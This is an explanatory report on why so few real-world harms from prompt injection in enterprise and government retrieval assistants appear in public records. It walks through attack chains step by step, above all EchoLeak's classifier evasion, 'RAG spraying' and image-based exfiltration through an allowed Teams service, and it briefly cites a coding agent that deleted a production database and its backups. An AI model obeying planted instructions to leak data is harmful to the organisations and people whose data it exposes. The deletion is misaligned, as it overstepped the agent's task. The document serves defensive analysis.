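# Missing incident data on prompt injection in government and enterprise retrieval-augmented generation systems

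## What is prompt injection in a retrieval system, and what counts as an incident?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, a program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction, causing the software to do something its operator or user did not want. Many companies and public bodies now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an assistant searches internal documents and passes what it finds to such a model. An attacker can target a RAG system without a password by putting instructions in a document that the assistant will later read.

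Researchers have shown since 2023 that the attack works on live products, yet few public records describe a real organisation suffering harm from it. Attacks may be rare or seldom work, or victims may fail to notice them, or notice and keep quiet. To tell these explanations apart, one has to know the steps between a hidden sentence in a file and an entry in a public record.

### How an assistant answers one question

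A hypothetical benefits office decides claims for housing support. Claimants send in payslips, tenancy agreements and letters through a website or by email. The office's AI assistant can search a corpus made up of these documents, staff manuals and past decisions. A caseworker opens a claim and asks the assistant whether the claimant has proved their income for the last three months.

When the papers arrived, the software extracted the text of each one and cut it into passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave the design its name, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, warn that long passages obscure the main point and short ones break up the meaning. An embedding model then turned each passage into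 a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar vectors. The software stored the vectors in an index.

When the caseworker sends the question, the software turns that into a vector too and looks for the passages whose vectors are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the dot product q·d of the question vector q and a passage vector d, divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when both vectors point the same way. The software keeps the best k passages, where k is small (Lewis and colleagues trained their system with 5 and 10). Often a second model re-orders a longer shortlist before the software selects the final k.

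Next the software joins the office's standing instructions, the caseworker's question and the chosen passages into a single text, the prompt. Lewis and colleagues placed the passages and the question end to end. Later systems use more elaborate templates, but the model still receives one text. It continues that text with an answer, which may contain links. In some products the model can also call tools, which in a benefits office might mean updating the case file or emailing the claimant.

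Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the document collection changes what such a system can answer, without retraining the model. This appeals to the office because a letter that arrives in the morning can inform an answer that afternoon. But anyone who can add a document also has some influence over the answers, and a benefits office can hardly exclude strangers, since its job is to take in their documents.

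### Where a planted instruction enters

Suppose a claimant's letter contains an extra sentence below the signature, in white type on a white page, instructing the model to describe the income evidence as complete. The caseworker sees an ordinary letter, but the software extracts the hidden sentence with the rest of the text. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of risks in language-model software, notes that injected text need not be visible to people as long as the model parses it. The sentence stays in the index with no effect until a question retrieves its passage. The system then adds the passage to the prompt, alongside the office's own instructions.

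The model may follow the stranger's instructions because it takes in the whole prompt, including the part the office wrote, as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can prevent the database attack by sending commands and values separately, so that the database engine cannot run a value as a command. Language models have no such separation underneath, and he argues that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete cure. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with privileges that a less privileged outsider can induce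 it to misuse.

Developers try to train models to distinguish instructions from data. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the operator's instructions, u the user's message and d the data, including retrieved documents. A well-trained model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on. In the vendor documents they summarise, retrieved passages rank lowest and have no authority. An injection succeeds when the model treats text in u or d as a high-authority instruction and its output breaks the rules in s or defeats the purpose of u. Models learn this ranking in training, but no internal mechanism enforces it. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement in the field that prompt injection is a problem to contain rather than solve.

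Ordinary documents also contain instructions, which makes attacks harder to identify. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) points to failures that begin with to-do notes, formatting hints and other harmless text that reads like an order. Benefits correspondence is full of such phrases. A claimant who writes "please disregard my last letter" is talking to the caseworker and isn't trying to attack the system. So a strange answer from the assistant does not by itself establish an attack. Text counts as a planted instruction only if somebody put it there to steer a model, and that intent is often hard to infer from the document.

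### Direct injection, indirect injection and false documents

The white sentence is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that reaches a model through content it reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and tested such attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, and on small applications built for the study. The delivery routes it describes include passive ones, such as leaving text on a web page for a search to retrieve, and active ones, such as emailing a mailbox that a model processes. A benefits office is open to both, although the uploaded letter is the more obvious route.

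In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. If the office also had a public chatbot, a claimant could type orders into it to try to make it reveal its instructions or promise a payment. The office would at least know which account typed them. In indirect injection, the user is an innocent caseworker, and nothing unusual appears in the logs of what users typed. A caseworker who pastes a claimant's letter into the chat box and asks for a summary falls between the two. Damianakis and Psounis treat text quoted in a user's message as having no authority, like a retrieved document, and it seems sensible to count this case as indirect because an outsider wrote the planted words.

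An attacker can also change a system's answers through corpus poisoning, which means adding or altering documents. The documents need not contain instructions, since false statements alone may be enough. For example, someone might add a forged circular with the wrong income limit to the office's manuals. The model would repeat the wrong limit while working as designed, and even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not prevent this.

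*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) measured how little false text an attacker needs to change a retrieval system's answers. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, but can neither read the corpus nor query the model. The search must return each false text for the chosen question, and the text must then lead the model to give the wrong answer. With five such texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the chosen questions. These were laboratory tests in which the attacker chose the questions in advance, so the figure shows that the attack is feasible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

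Zou and colleagues add that false statements are harder to detect than planted instructions, which detectors had caught with high accuracy in earlier studies. That accuracy may be overstated, at least for detectors that look for known phrases, because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The difference still affects how incidents are counted. A forged payslip would also mislead a human reader, and the office would probably record it as ordinary fraud, whatever part the assistant had played.

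### What an attack can lead to

Prompt injection could have four kinds of result at the benefits office. The first is exfiltration, in which data goes to a party with no right to it. For example, the assistant's answer might include a link whose address contains another claimant's details, which would reach an outside server when the caseworker's browser opened the link. The second is a false answer, which might report missing evidence as complete or leave out a document that counts against the claim. The third is an unauthorised action, such as a changed case file or an email that nobody approved, which requires an assistant with tools. The fourth is a useless answer, which planted text can cause by blocking a function or corrupting the search. Greshake and colleagues listed versions of all four in 2023 and demonstrated several of them, including deliberately wrong summaries in Bing Chat.

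Which of these can happen depends largely on what the office has connected to the model. David C's rule of thumb is that an injected model with tools is as dangerous as an attacker with access to those tools. An assistant that sees one claim at a time, calls no tools and shows no links can still produce a false or useless answer, but it has no obvious way to send data out. If the same model can also search every claim and write emails, a single letter could expose the data of thousands of people.

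### From a planted sentence to a public record

For the public to learn that such an attack harmed someone, it has to get through six stages:

1. Planted: somebody puts an instruction into a document that an assistant can search.
2. Retrieved: a real question brings the passage containing it into the prompt.
3. Obeyed: the model's output follows the planted text against the wishes of the operator or the user.
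4. Consequential: a real organisation or person suffers for it, as when the office pays a claim on the strength of a false summary.
5. Noticed: someone recognises that planted text was the cause.
6. Reported: an account reaches a place where outsiders can find it, such as a news story or an incident database.

Attacks can fail at any of these points, and retrieval stops more of them than one might guess. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with malicious text planted in 11 standard test collections. Natural questions never retrieved the text unless it had been shaped for the search, but text shaped for a particular question was retrieved almost every time. The paper criticises earlier experiments for assuming that the model already had the planted text in front of it, for instance because the user asked about the latest email. That criticism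 is fair for a large general corpus, but the benefits office is closer to those earlier experiments because the caseworker asks about the same claim that the attacker's letter belongs to. A genuine letter about income matches a question about income well, so a sentence planted in the same passage is retrieved with it.

Models also decline to follow many of the malicious instructions they retrieve. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the model carried out the harmful action and its visible reply gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which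 action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, not a measure of how often real attacks occur. Such rates go out of date quickly. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for attacks through a web browser, which succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6. Testing has continued, with several more rounds of the competition up to August 2026 and then a public bug bounty on the same problem, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

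The stages give fairly exact meanings to three terms that people often confuse. An attempt is a planted instruction in real content, so it needs only the first stage. The white sentence in the letter is an attempt even if no caseworker ever opens the claim. A demonstrated exploit is an attack that researchers have shown to work on a real product without harm to a real party. The system retrieves the text and the model follows it, but the attack does not reach the fourth stage. A realised incident is an attack that has passed the fourth stage, and someone has suffered a consequence. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) draws the same line in its catalogue of public disclosures. It classifies EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as demonstrated because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

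An event can meet the definition of a realised incident without anyone noticing it. Researchers who demonstrate an exploit, however, plant the text themselves, know what to look for and usually want to publish. We should therefore expect public records to contain many demonstrations and few realised incidents, even if realised incidents are common.

### Why a thin record is hard to read

The number of publicly reported incidents, R, is a product:

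R = N × r × o × c × n × p

Here N is the number of planted instructions, and r is the share of them that some real question retrieves. Of the retrieved instructions, o is the share that the system obeys. Then c is the share of obeyed instructions that have a consequence, n is the share of consequences that someone notices, and p is the share of noticed cases that reach the public. If R is small, at least one factor must be small, but we can't tell which from R alone. The table shows three cases with invented numbers, each ending in one public report.

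| Number of cases | Few attacks | Few successes | Poor detection and little reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Retrieved | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Obeyed | 2 | 2 | 200 |
| Consequential | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Noticed | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Reported | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows a hundred times as much harm as either of the other two. The first two columns have the same harm today but different prospects. Where few people attack, the office's defences have hardly been tested, and harm could rise as soon as somebody finds a way to profit. Where many attack and nearly all fail, some of the defences are working, but how long that lasts depends on which ones. If the search leaves out malicious passages because they are irrelevant, attackers could learn to write passages that it retrieves, as the results of Chang and colleagues suggest. A model's resistance may improve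 or weaken with the next version. If attacks fail only because the assistant has no tools, the protection ends when the office connects it to email.

Losses at the last two stages are more serious because the harm is already happening. If nobody notices an injection, the office keeps trusting answers that a stranger has shaped, and claimants may lose money or privacy without learning why. An office that notices one but doesn't disclose it publicly can at least repair its own system, but the next office makes the same mistake.

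The factors also influence one another. Attackers who see their text ignored have less reason to plant more of it. An office that has never heard of a case has less reason to search its files for one, so when few cases are reported, few are noticed, and the record stays small regardless of how many letters contain planted text.

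## Which attacks on corporate assistants are on record, and did any cause real harm?

The public record of attacks on corporate assistants consists almost entirely of demonstrations. Since 2024 security researchers have made live products from Microsoft, Google and Slack leak data in tests. None of the accounts discussed below, the latest from December 2026, documents an organisation that suffered harm because its assistant retrieved a planted instruction. That includes a few cases that at first look like exceptions. How reassuring this is depends partly on the vendors, who are often the only ones able to check whether anyone exploited a flaw before it was fixed.

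### EchoLeak, from email to outgoing data

EchoLeak is the best-documented case. Its target, Microsoft 365 Copilot, is built into Microsoft's office programs and answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Only employees can query it, but anyone can add text to what it searches by emailing one of them. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the AI security company Aim Security, built a working attack that needed only one email, and reported it privately to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches each step of the attack to the defence it got past.

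The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to catch injected instructions. Aim Labs addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI, so the email resembled ordinary office correspondence and the classifier did not flag it. Ravia thinks such emails are inherently hard to detect, and adds that developers would need good collections of real injections to train a better classifier, but that these are scarce.

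Copilot then had to retrieve the email. A short text on one subject has a single vector, which is close to those of only a few questions. Aim Labs therefore wrote a very long email that the software would split into many passages, and repeated the instructions under headings on topics staff often ask about, such as onboarding and leave. Ravia calls this RAG spraying. The team also considered altering individual characters to spread copies of the same instructions more widely among the vectors. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, this lowered the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7. Microsoft does not publish which embedding model Copilot uses, but the plain headings were enough. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but gives no rate.

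When an employee asked such a question, the planted passage entered the prompt alongside the employee's own material. It contained instructions to find the most sensitive information there and write it into a web address. According to Ravia, the information could be anything in the model's context, including the whole chat history and every file or message Copilot had fetched. Aim Labs named the problem an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation directs the model to data inside it.

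Getting the data out took several more steps. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing links in Markdown, the formatting notation the model uses. The employee would still have had to click such a link, so the researchers had Copilot write an image instead, because browsers fetch images automatically. The Copilot page only accepted images from a list of approved addresses, many of them Microsoft's own. The researchers first got around this through SharePoint, but that worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. They then used a Teams service on the approved list that would fetch any outside address given to it. The browser sent its request to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker's server with the stolen text inside the address. The planted text also told Copilot not to mention the email,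 so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee does not have to open the email or click on anything. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the employee still has to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email. Someone who uses Copilot every day would probably do so sooner or later, and the spraying was meant to make that more likely.

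Microsoft began repairs in the spring and completed the fix on its own servers in May 2025. On 11 June it published an advisory under the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws, and Aim Labs published its research. The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* puts the time from report to full repair at five months. Customers had nothing to install, and to Ravia's knowledge no administrator setting would have stopped the attack before the fix. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

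### "Real-world" or only demonstrated?

Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system, while Kumar and colleagues' registry lists it as demonstrated only. The two papers agree on the facts. Reddy and Gujral use "real-world" to mean that the attack worked in a product with thousands of business customers and its filters switched on. They contrast it with earlier attacks, which people had largely considered theoretical. They also write that coordinated disclosure "prevented harm", and they report no exploitation by real attackers.

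Kumar and colleagues distinguish a realised incident from a demonstrated exploit by whether anyone was harmed. If someone later discovered a campaign that had used EchoLeak against companies, that campaign could get its own record.

Kumar and colleagues' usage is better for counting harm. Researchers carried out the only exfiltration on record, but Reddy and Gujral's introduction describes EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration", which, read alone, suggests that a thief took a company's files.

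This confusion appears in at least one widely used source. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers news about AI and attaches a machine-written explanation of why each event counts as an incident or only a hazard. The OECD asks readers not to treat the contents as its official view. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), on a later Copilot flaw, treats the harm as real on the grounds that someone exploited the flaw before Microsoft patched it, but Microsoft's own record lists "No" under exploitation. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) treats a demonstration as a sign of realised harm "or at least a direct pathway to harm". OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) uses "realized" for an attack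 found by Johann Rehberger and other researchers, which combined prompt injection with a technique for extracting data. A reader who relied on these labels would count three Copilot breaches, although none of the three entries identifies a victim.

### Other attacks on live assistants

In 2024, before EchoLeak, a similar attack targeted Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat program Slack. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) list the case in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* and credit it to the security company PromptArmor. The attacker posted a message in a public channel. Slack AI read it and leaked information from the victim's private channels through a malicious link. Much as in EchoLeak, the attacker could write to one part of the corpus and the model could read another, but here the victim had to click the link.

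GeminiJack was a similar attack on Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching company data. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* summarises the case from a report by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit. Text planted in a Google Doc or calendar entry made the assistant send data to an outside server when a search retrieved it. Google later separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, another of its search products. That appears to be a deeper change than correcting a link filter, but it does not show whether anyone had used the flaw. Akto, which sells security for AI agents, describes a comparable attack on Salesforce's Agentforce called ForcedLeak. A planted record in a data source could make the agent send out personal and business data without the attacker logging in to Salesforce.

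Two of the 2026 cases worked differently, although the press described them in much the same words. Varonis, a data security company, found both. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that in SearchLeak, the victim clicks a link to Copilot whose address contains an instruction. Copilot treats this as the user's own request and searches the mailbox, OneDrive or SharePoint for whatever the attacker wants. A timing flaw in the display of a half-written answer then lets an image load, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetches the attacker's address with the data in it. Retrieval supplies the data but does not deliver the instruction, so a company that scanned its whole corpus for planted text would not find this attack.

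The other Varonis case, CoSnitch, is probably the source of a report that Microsoft 365 Copilot had leaked a password. Varonis published CoSnitch on 18 August 2026. Two days later, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentioned that a secret input had caused the assistant to exfiltrate a password earlier that week. Accounts differ on which product was affected. Techzine's *Copilot reveals how it got hacked*, which relies on the news site Ars Technica, also names Microsoft 365 Copilot. But the United Nations University (UNU) places the flaw only in Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and states that the attack did not affect the enterprise product. ilsoftware.it's *Microsoft Copilot svela l'input segreto che ha permesso di violarlo* likewise says the research mainly concerns Copilot Personal, and warns against confusing it with the enterprise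 flaws. These two accounts are more specific, so the August case probably does not belong among attacks on corporate assistants.

CoSnitch also began with a link. By questioning Copilot about its own workings, the researchers learned of an undocumented setting that ran an instruction as soon as the page opened. The instruction could then draw on whatever the user had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar. The attack also included a separate indirect injection, in which a web page that Copilot summarised could write lasting instructions into Copilot's memory. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix in August 2026. None of these accounts mentions a victim, and Varonis found no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

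The newest case, ReLeak, again involves email. On 3 December 2026 the team that had found EchoLeak, by then working as Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts, and Microsoft's injection defences again failed to stop them. The first attack sent data out through an image address that Bing fetched. In the second, Copilot created Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF files containing web addresses, which Microsoft's background systems then opened. The third escaped the supposedly isolated environment where Copilot runs code. Microsoft had fixed all three by mid-November. The 2025 fixes had evidently blocked particular routes for sending data out but left the model as likely as before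 to treat a stranger's email as an instruction.

The table compares the better-documented cases. A dash means that the accounts cited here give no answer.

| Case | Content read | Data at risk | Finder | Exploitation known to the vendor | CVE issued | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Email from outside | Anything in Copilot's context, including emails, files and chats | Aim Labs | None, according to Microsoft | CVE-2025-32711 | On Microsoft's servers, May 2025 |
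| GeminiJack (Gemini Enterprise) | Shared documents, calendar entries | Company data | – | – | – | Google separated it from Vertex AI Search |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise) | Instruction inside a link | Mailbox, OneDrive, SharePoint | Varonis | None, according to Microsoft | CVE-2026-42824 | On Microsoft's servers, by June 2026 |
| CoSnitch (Copilot Personal) | Instruction inside a link; web pages | Connected email, files and calendar; past chats | Varonis | – (Varonis found no evidence) | CVE-2026-24301 | 18 August 2026 |
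| ReLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Email from outside | Emails, documents, financial information | Cato AI Labs | – (Cato knew of no affected customers) | Three, two of them not yet public in December 2026 | September to November 2026 |

Microsoft's products appear most often in the table, but they are widely used and the same two research teams repeatedly study them, so the count does not show that they are the weakest. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the website of Kumar and colleagues' catalogue, warns that counts reflect who publishes rather than who gets attacked, and this applies here too.

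### The search for a realised incident

That catalogue holds 487 records. Kumar and colleagues sort some of them by how each event became public and how independently the system acted. Three are events "in the wild" involving an "assistant", and in two of these somebody suffered real harm. Those two would be the missing incidents if they were indirect injections against corporate RAG systems.

The paper does not support that reading. Kumar and colleagues print the counts without the record numbers, so the events cannot be identified from their table. They use "assistant" for a level of autonomy rather than a type of product, so the label can apply to a consumer chatbot as well as a corporate search tool. "In the wild" covers misuse as well as attacks. They record the type of product and the route of attack in other fields, which the table omits. Until somebody checks those fields for the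 three records, the two realised cases are worth following up but are not evidence of a retrieval attack.

A third realised case involving an assistant became known through responsible disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately so that the vendor can fix it. Of the realised cases of this kind that the paper describes, the best fit is a record of Copilot returning private code repositories and live secrets from a cache. The harm was real, since working credentials had reached people with no right to them. But the short description contains no mention of a planted instruction. The system seems to have retrieved material it should no longer have held, which can happen without anyone trying to steer the model.

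People also often cite an incident involving Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. In July 2025, an update to its extension for Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software, contained a prompt telling the assistant to delete files, shut down servers and remove data from the cloud. Amazon issued a patch and a security bulletin two days later. The incident often appears alongside indirect injections, as in Help Net Security's summary, which lists it with GeminiJack.

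The resemblance is superficial, because the hostile text was part of the software and didn't have to be retrieved by a search that matched an employee's question. In the notation of section 1, the attack changed the operator's instructions s and left the retrieved data d alone. A model that gave every retrieved document the lowest priority would still have treated the text as coming from its developer. A company prevents this kind of attack by controlling who can change its code and checking each release, and filters on incoming documents would not help. Unlike EchoLeak, the Amazon Q case is evidence that somebody tried to turn a company's assistant against its users, but it doesn't show how often retrieval attacks happen. Help Net Security's account doesn't mention any customer who lost files.

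The newer reports do not fill the gap either. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise IT systems* listed a breach that an unnamed organisation had reported to Spain's data protection authority. The intruder had changed personal data and gained access to invoices, so there was a real victim, and a regulator is looking into the case. But the intruder used an AI agent to exploit flaws in an application, and the organisation's own assistant, if it had one, plays no part in the account. Serpa and colleagues' list includes a car dealership whose sales chatbot accepted an offer of one dollar for a new car in 2023, after which the vendor withdrew the chatbot. The attacker was the customer typing to the chatbot, so this was a direct injection, and the result was mildly embarrassing.

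A much wider search supports the same conclusion. For the data security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) reviewed 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, and confirmed 344 as relevant to enterprises. In 188 of these, an autonomous system did the damage with no attacker involved. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and then its backups during a routine task. Serious harm from companies' AI systems therefore does sometimes become public, whether the companies admit it or others report it. A retrieval attack with equally dramatic results would probably have become public too. This reasoning applies much less to quiet theft, because a company is less likely to notice that an email was copied than that a database was deleted.

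### What "no evidence of exploitation" can mean

The main evidence on quiet theft comes from vendors. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory on EchoLeak, lists "No" under exploitation. Other accounts of Microsoft's position vary in strength. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports the company as saying that nobody had exploited the flaw yet. A press report held by the AI Incident Database says that Microsoft had no evidence of exploitation, "so this flaw impacted no customers". Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

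The word "so" in that press report is unjustified. "No customers" follows from a lack of evidence only if Microsoft ran a search that would have found an attack, and the advisory does not state which logs Microsoft searched, how far back they went or what it looked for. A year later, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the record for SearchLeak, contained the same one-word answer and the same standard paragraph about a flaw already fully mitigated, again without describing a search.

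If the field means only that the company knows of no exploitation, "No" is a truthful entry in any of three cases. Engineers may have checked complete records from the whole period in which the flaw existed for any traffic that such an attack must produce. They may have searched the last few months for emails resembling the one that Aim Labs sent, and missed any with different wording. Or perhaps no customer had complained.

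A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let π be the probability we would give to exploitation before hearing from the vendor, and D the probability that the vendor's search would have found it if it had happened. If the search never raises a false alarm, then after the vendor reports no evidence the probability of exploitation is

P = π(1 − D) / (1 − πD)

Suppose the probability starts at 10%. It falls to about 1% after a thorough search (D = 0.9), but only to about 9% after a cursory one (D = 0.1). These figures are invented, but every such statement depends on some value of D, and readers who are not told the value tend to assume it is high.

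There is some reason to think that D could have been high for EchoLeak. The stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's own Teams service, so each theft should have produced a request from Teams to an outside server, with an unusually long or odd address. Microsoft was better placed than any victim to look for such requests. The same is true of SearchLeak and two of the ReLeak attacks, in which Bing or Microsoft's background systems made the final request. It is unclear whether Microsoft kept records of these requests, or for how long.

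Attacks might still have gone undetected for several reasons. Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had integrated Copilot by mid-2024, half a year before Aim Labs built its attack, and no source cited here gives the date the flaw first appeared. A search that began in January 2025 might have missed earlier attacks, made when nobody was watching for them. Aim Labs also reported several versions of the attack, which used different Microsoft services and would have left different traces. Victims could hardly have helped, since people don't report a broken image in a chat window.

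The logs themselves may have been incomplete. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) gathers press reports from August 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot could give access to files without leaving an entry in the audit log, the customer's record of who opened what. If that fault already existed while EchoLeak was unpatched, a customer who checked the log for suspicious access could have found nothing even after a theft. Microsoft may have had complete internal records, but outsiders cannot tell.

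Third-party records do little to confirm that nobody exploited EchoLeak. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces the official EchoLeak record, in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) marks exploitation as "none". CISA entered this on 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public, and had not changed it by November 2026. Nothing in the record suggests that CISA examined Copilot's logs. The same page gives the flaw a score of about 7% on EPSS, a statistical forecast of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, but that score dates from November 2026, some eighteen months after Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers. Fields like these are meant to help administrators decide what to patch first, and they are poor evidence of what happened inside a cloud service.

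Varonis, which discovered CoSnitch, found no evidence of attacks using it, and Cato, which discovered ReLeak, knew of no customers harmed through it. These statements are similarly limited because neither company runs Copilot. They can speak for their own research and perhaps their own clients, but only Microsoft could search for attacks across all customers.

A flaw stays usable until the vendor fixes it, and an attacker may find it in the meantime. EchoLeak remained at least partly open for about four months after its discovery, and CoSnitch for eight. In August 2026 SC Media reported that a researcher at the security company Adversa had made Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company, send out users' chats by hiding encrypted instructions in a web page. Musk's company had known about the flaw since June, and the attack still worked. While a flaw is open, a vendor's report of no exploitation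 so far may be out of date within a week.

A vendor could make its statement far more informative, with little effort, by reporting whether its search detected known tests. Aim Labs ran its attack against the live product, so its tests should have left the same traces as a real attack. If Microsoft had said that its search found those tests and nothing else back to a stated date, readers would know that the method could detect at least one known attack. Without such a check, readers can't tell whether a search found nothing because there were no attacks or because it couldn't detect them.

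How far to trust the bare "No" also depends on the size of the attack. Suppose a search has a chance d of catching any single theft, independently of the others. It misses all of m thefts with probability (1 − d)^m. Even if d is only 0.1, the search would miss one theft nine times in ten but would miss all of fifty thefts only about once in two hundred. If investigators search in the wrong place altogether, the chances of catching each theft are not independent, and more thefts don't make detection more likely. Still, Microsoft's statement on EchoLeak is probably fair evidence against a campaign that hit many companies, but weak evidence against a careful intruder who sent one email to one firm.

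## What is known about government systems?

Public bodies use assistants much like those in the last section, and often buy the same products. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 12 selected agencies in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Over half of them mainly buy generative AI instead of building it. An agency that used Microsoft 365 Copilot before May 2025 was presumably as vulnerable to EchoLeak as any company using it.

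Even less is documented about government systems than about company systems. The sources reviewed here contain one published test of a government assistant and no confirmed case in which an instruction planted by an outsider steered one. Those sources are federal guidance and inventories, GAO's review, press coverage and publications by security organisations. They do not include inspector-general reports, security audits of individual systems or parliamentary answers, any of which might describe a case that the press never reported.

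### How many government assistants search documents?

A lack of recorded incidents means more if many systems were exposed, so a count of government RAG systems would help. The US federal government publishes a yearly inventory of its uses of AI, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) released the latest edition on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 use cases at 56 agencies, including 1,818 that were deployed or in pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The total is more than double the previous year's 1,757, a figure from Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

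Some of that growth comes from changes in reporting. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the increase at only 69%, which implies about 2,130 use cases in 2024, and warns that agencies self-report and some offices are unsure what to include. NASA alone reported 425 use cases. FedScoop calculated this as an increase of about 2,260%, which implies about 18 the year before and would make NASA responsible for roughly a fifth of the federal increase. NASA officials had told GAO that a clarified definition of research and development lowered their 2024 total, so the later jump may partly reflect a change in what they thought they had to report.

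OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field an agency might have to fill in for the AI inventory. None records whether a system retrieves documents, who can add to its corpus or which tools the model can call, all of which affect its exposure to prompt injection. One field covers the data used to train, fine-tune or evaluate the model, but a RAG system reads most of its documents after those steps. An agency may mention retrieval in a free-text description, but the results of a search for such mentions would depend on how each office chose to describe its software.

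Many RAG systems may not have their own inventory entries. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including "searching for agency information using a knowledge retrieval system". An agency can report such a use once even if many offices have it. If all 56 agencies did so, the inventory would gain 56 entries, regardless of how many systems they had. The list also includes sorting incoming email, summarising long reports and managing help-desk tickets, all of which involve giving a model text written by other people. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) lists individual and consolidated use cases in separate files, so anyone who counts only the individual file will miss ordinary document search.

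Agencies must still list "high-impact" uses one by one. In these uses, the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, someone's access to housing or a government programme. The assistant in section 1, which caseworkers use to check whether a claimant has proved their income, might well qualify. A tool that only searches the staff manuals probably would not, although a forged circular in those manuals could affect every claim the office decides.

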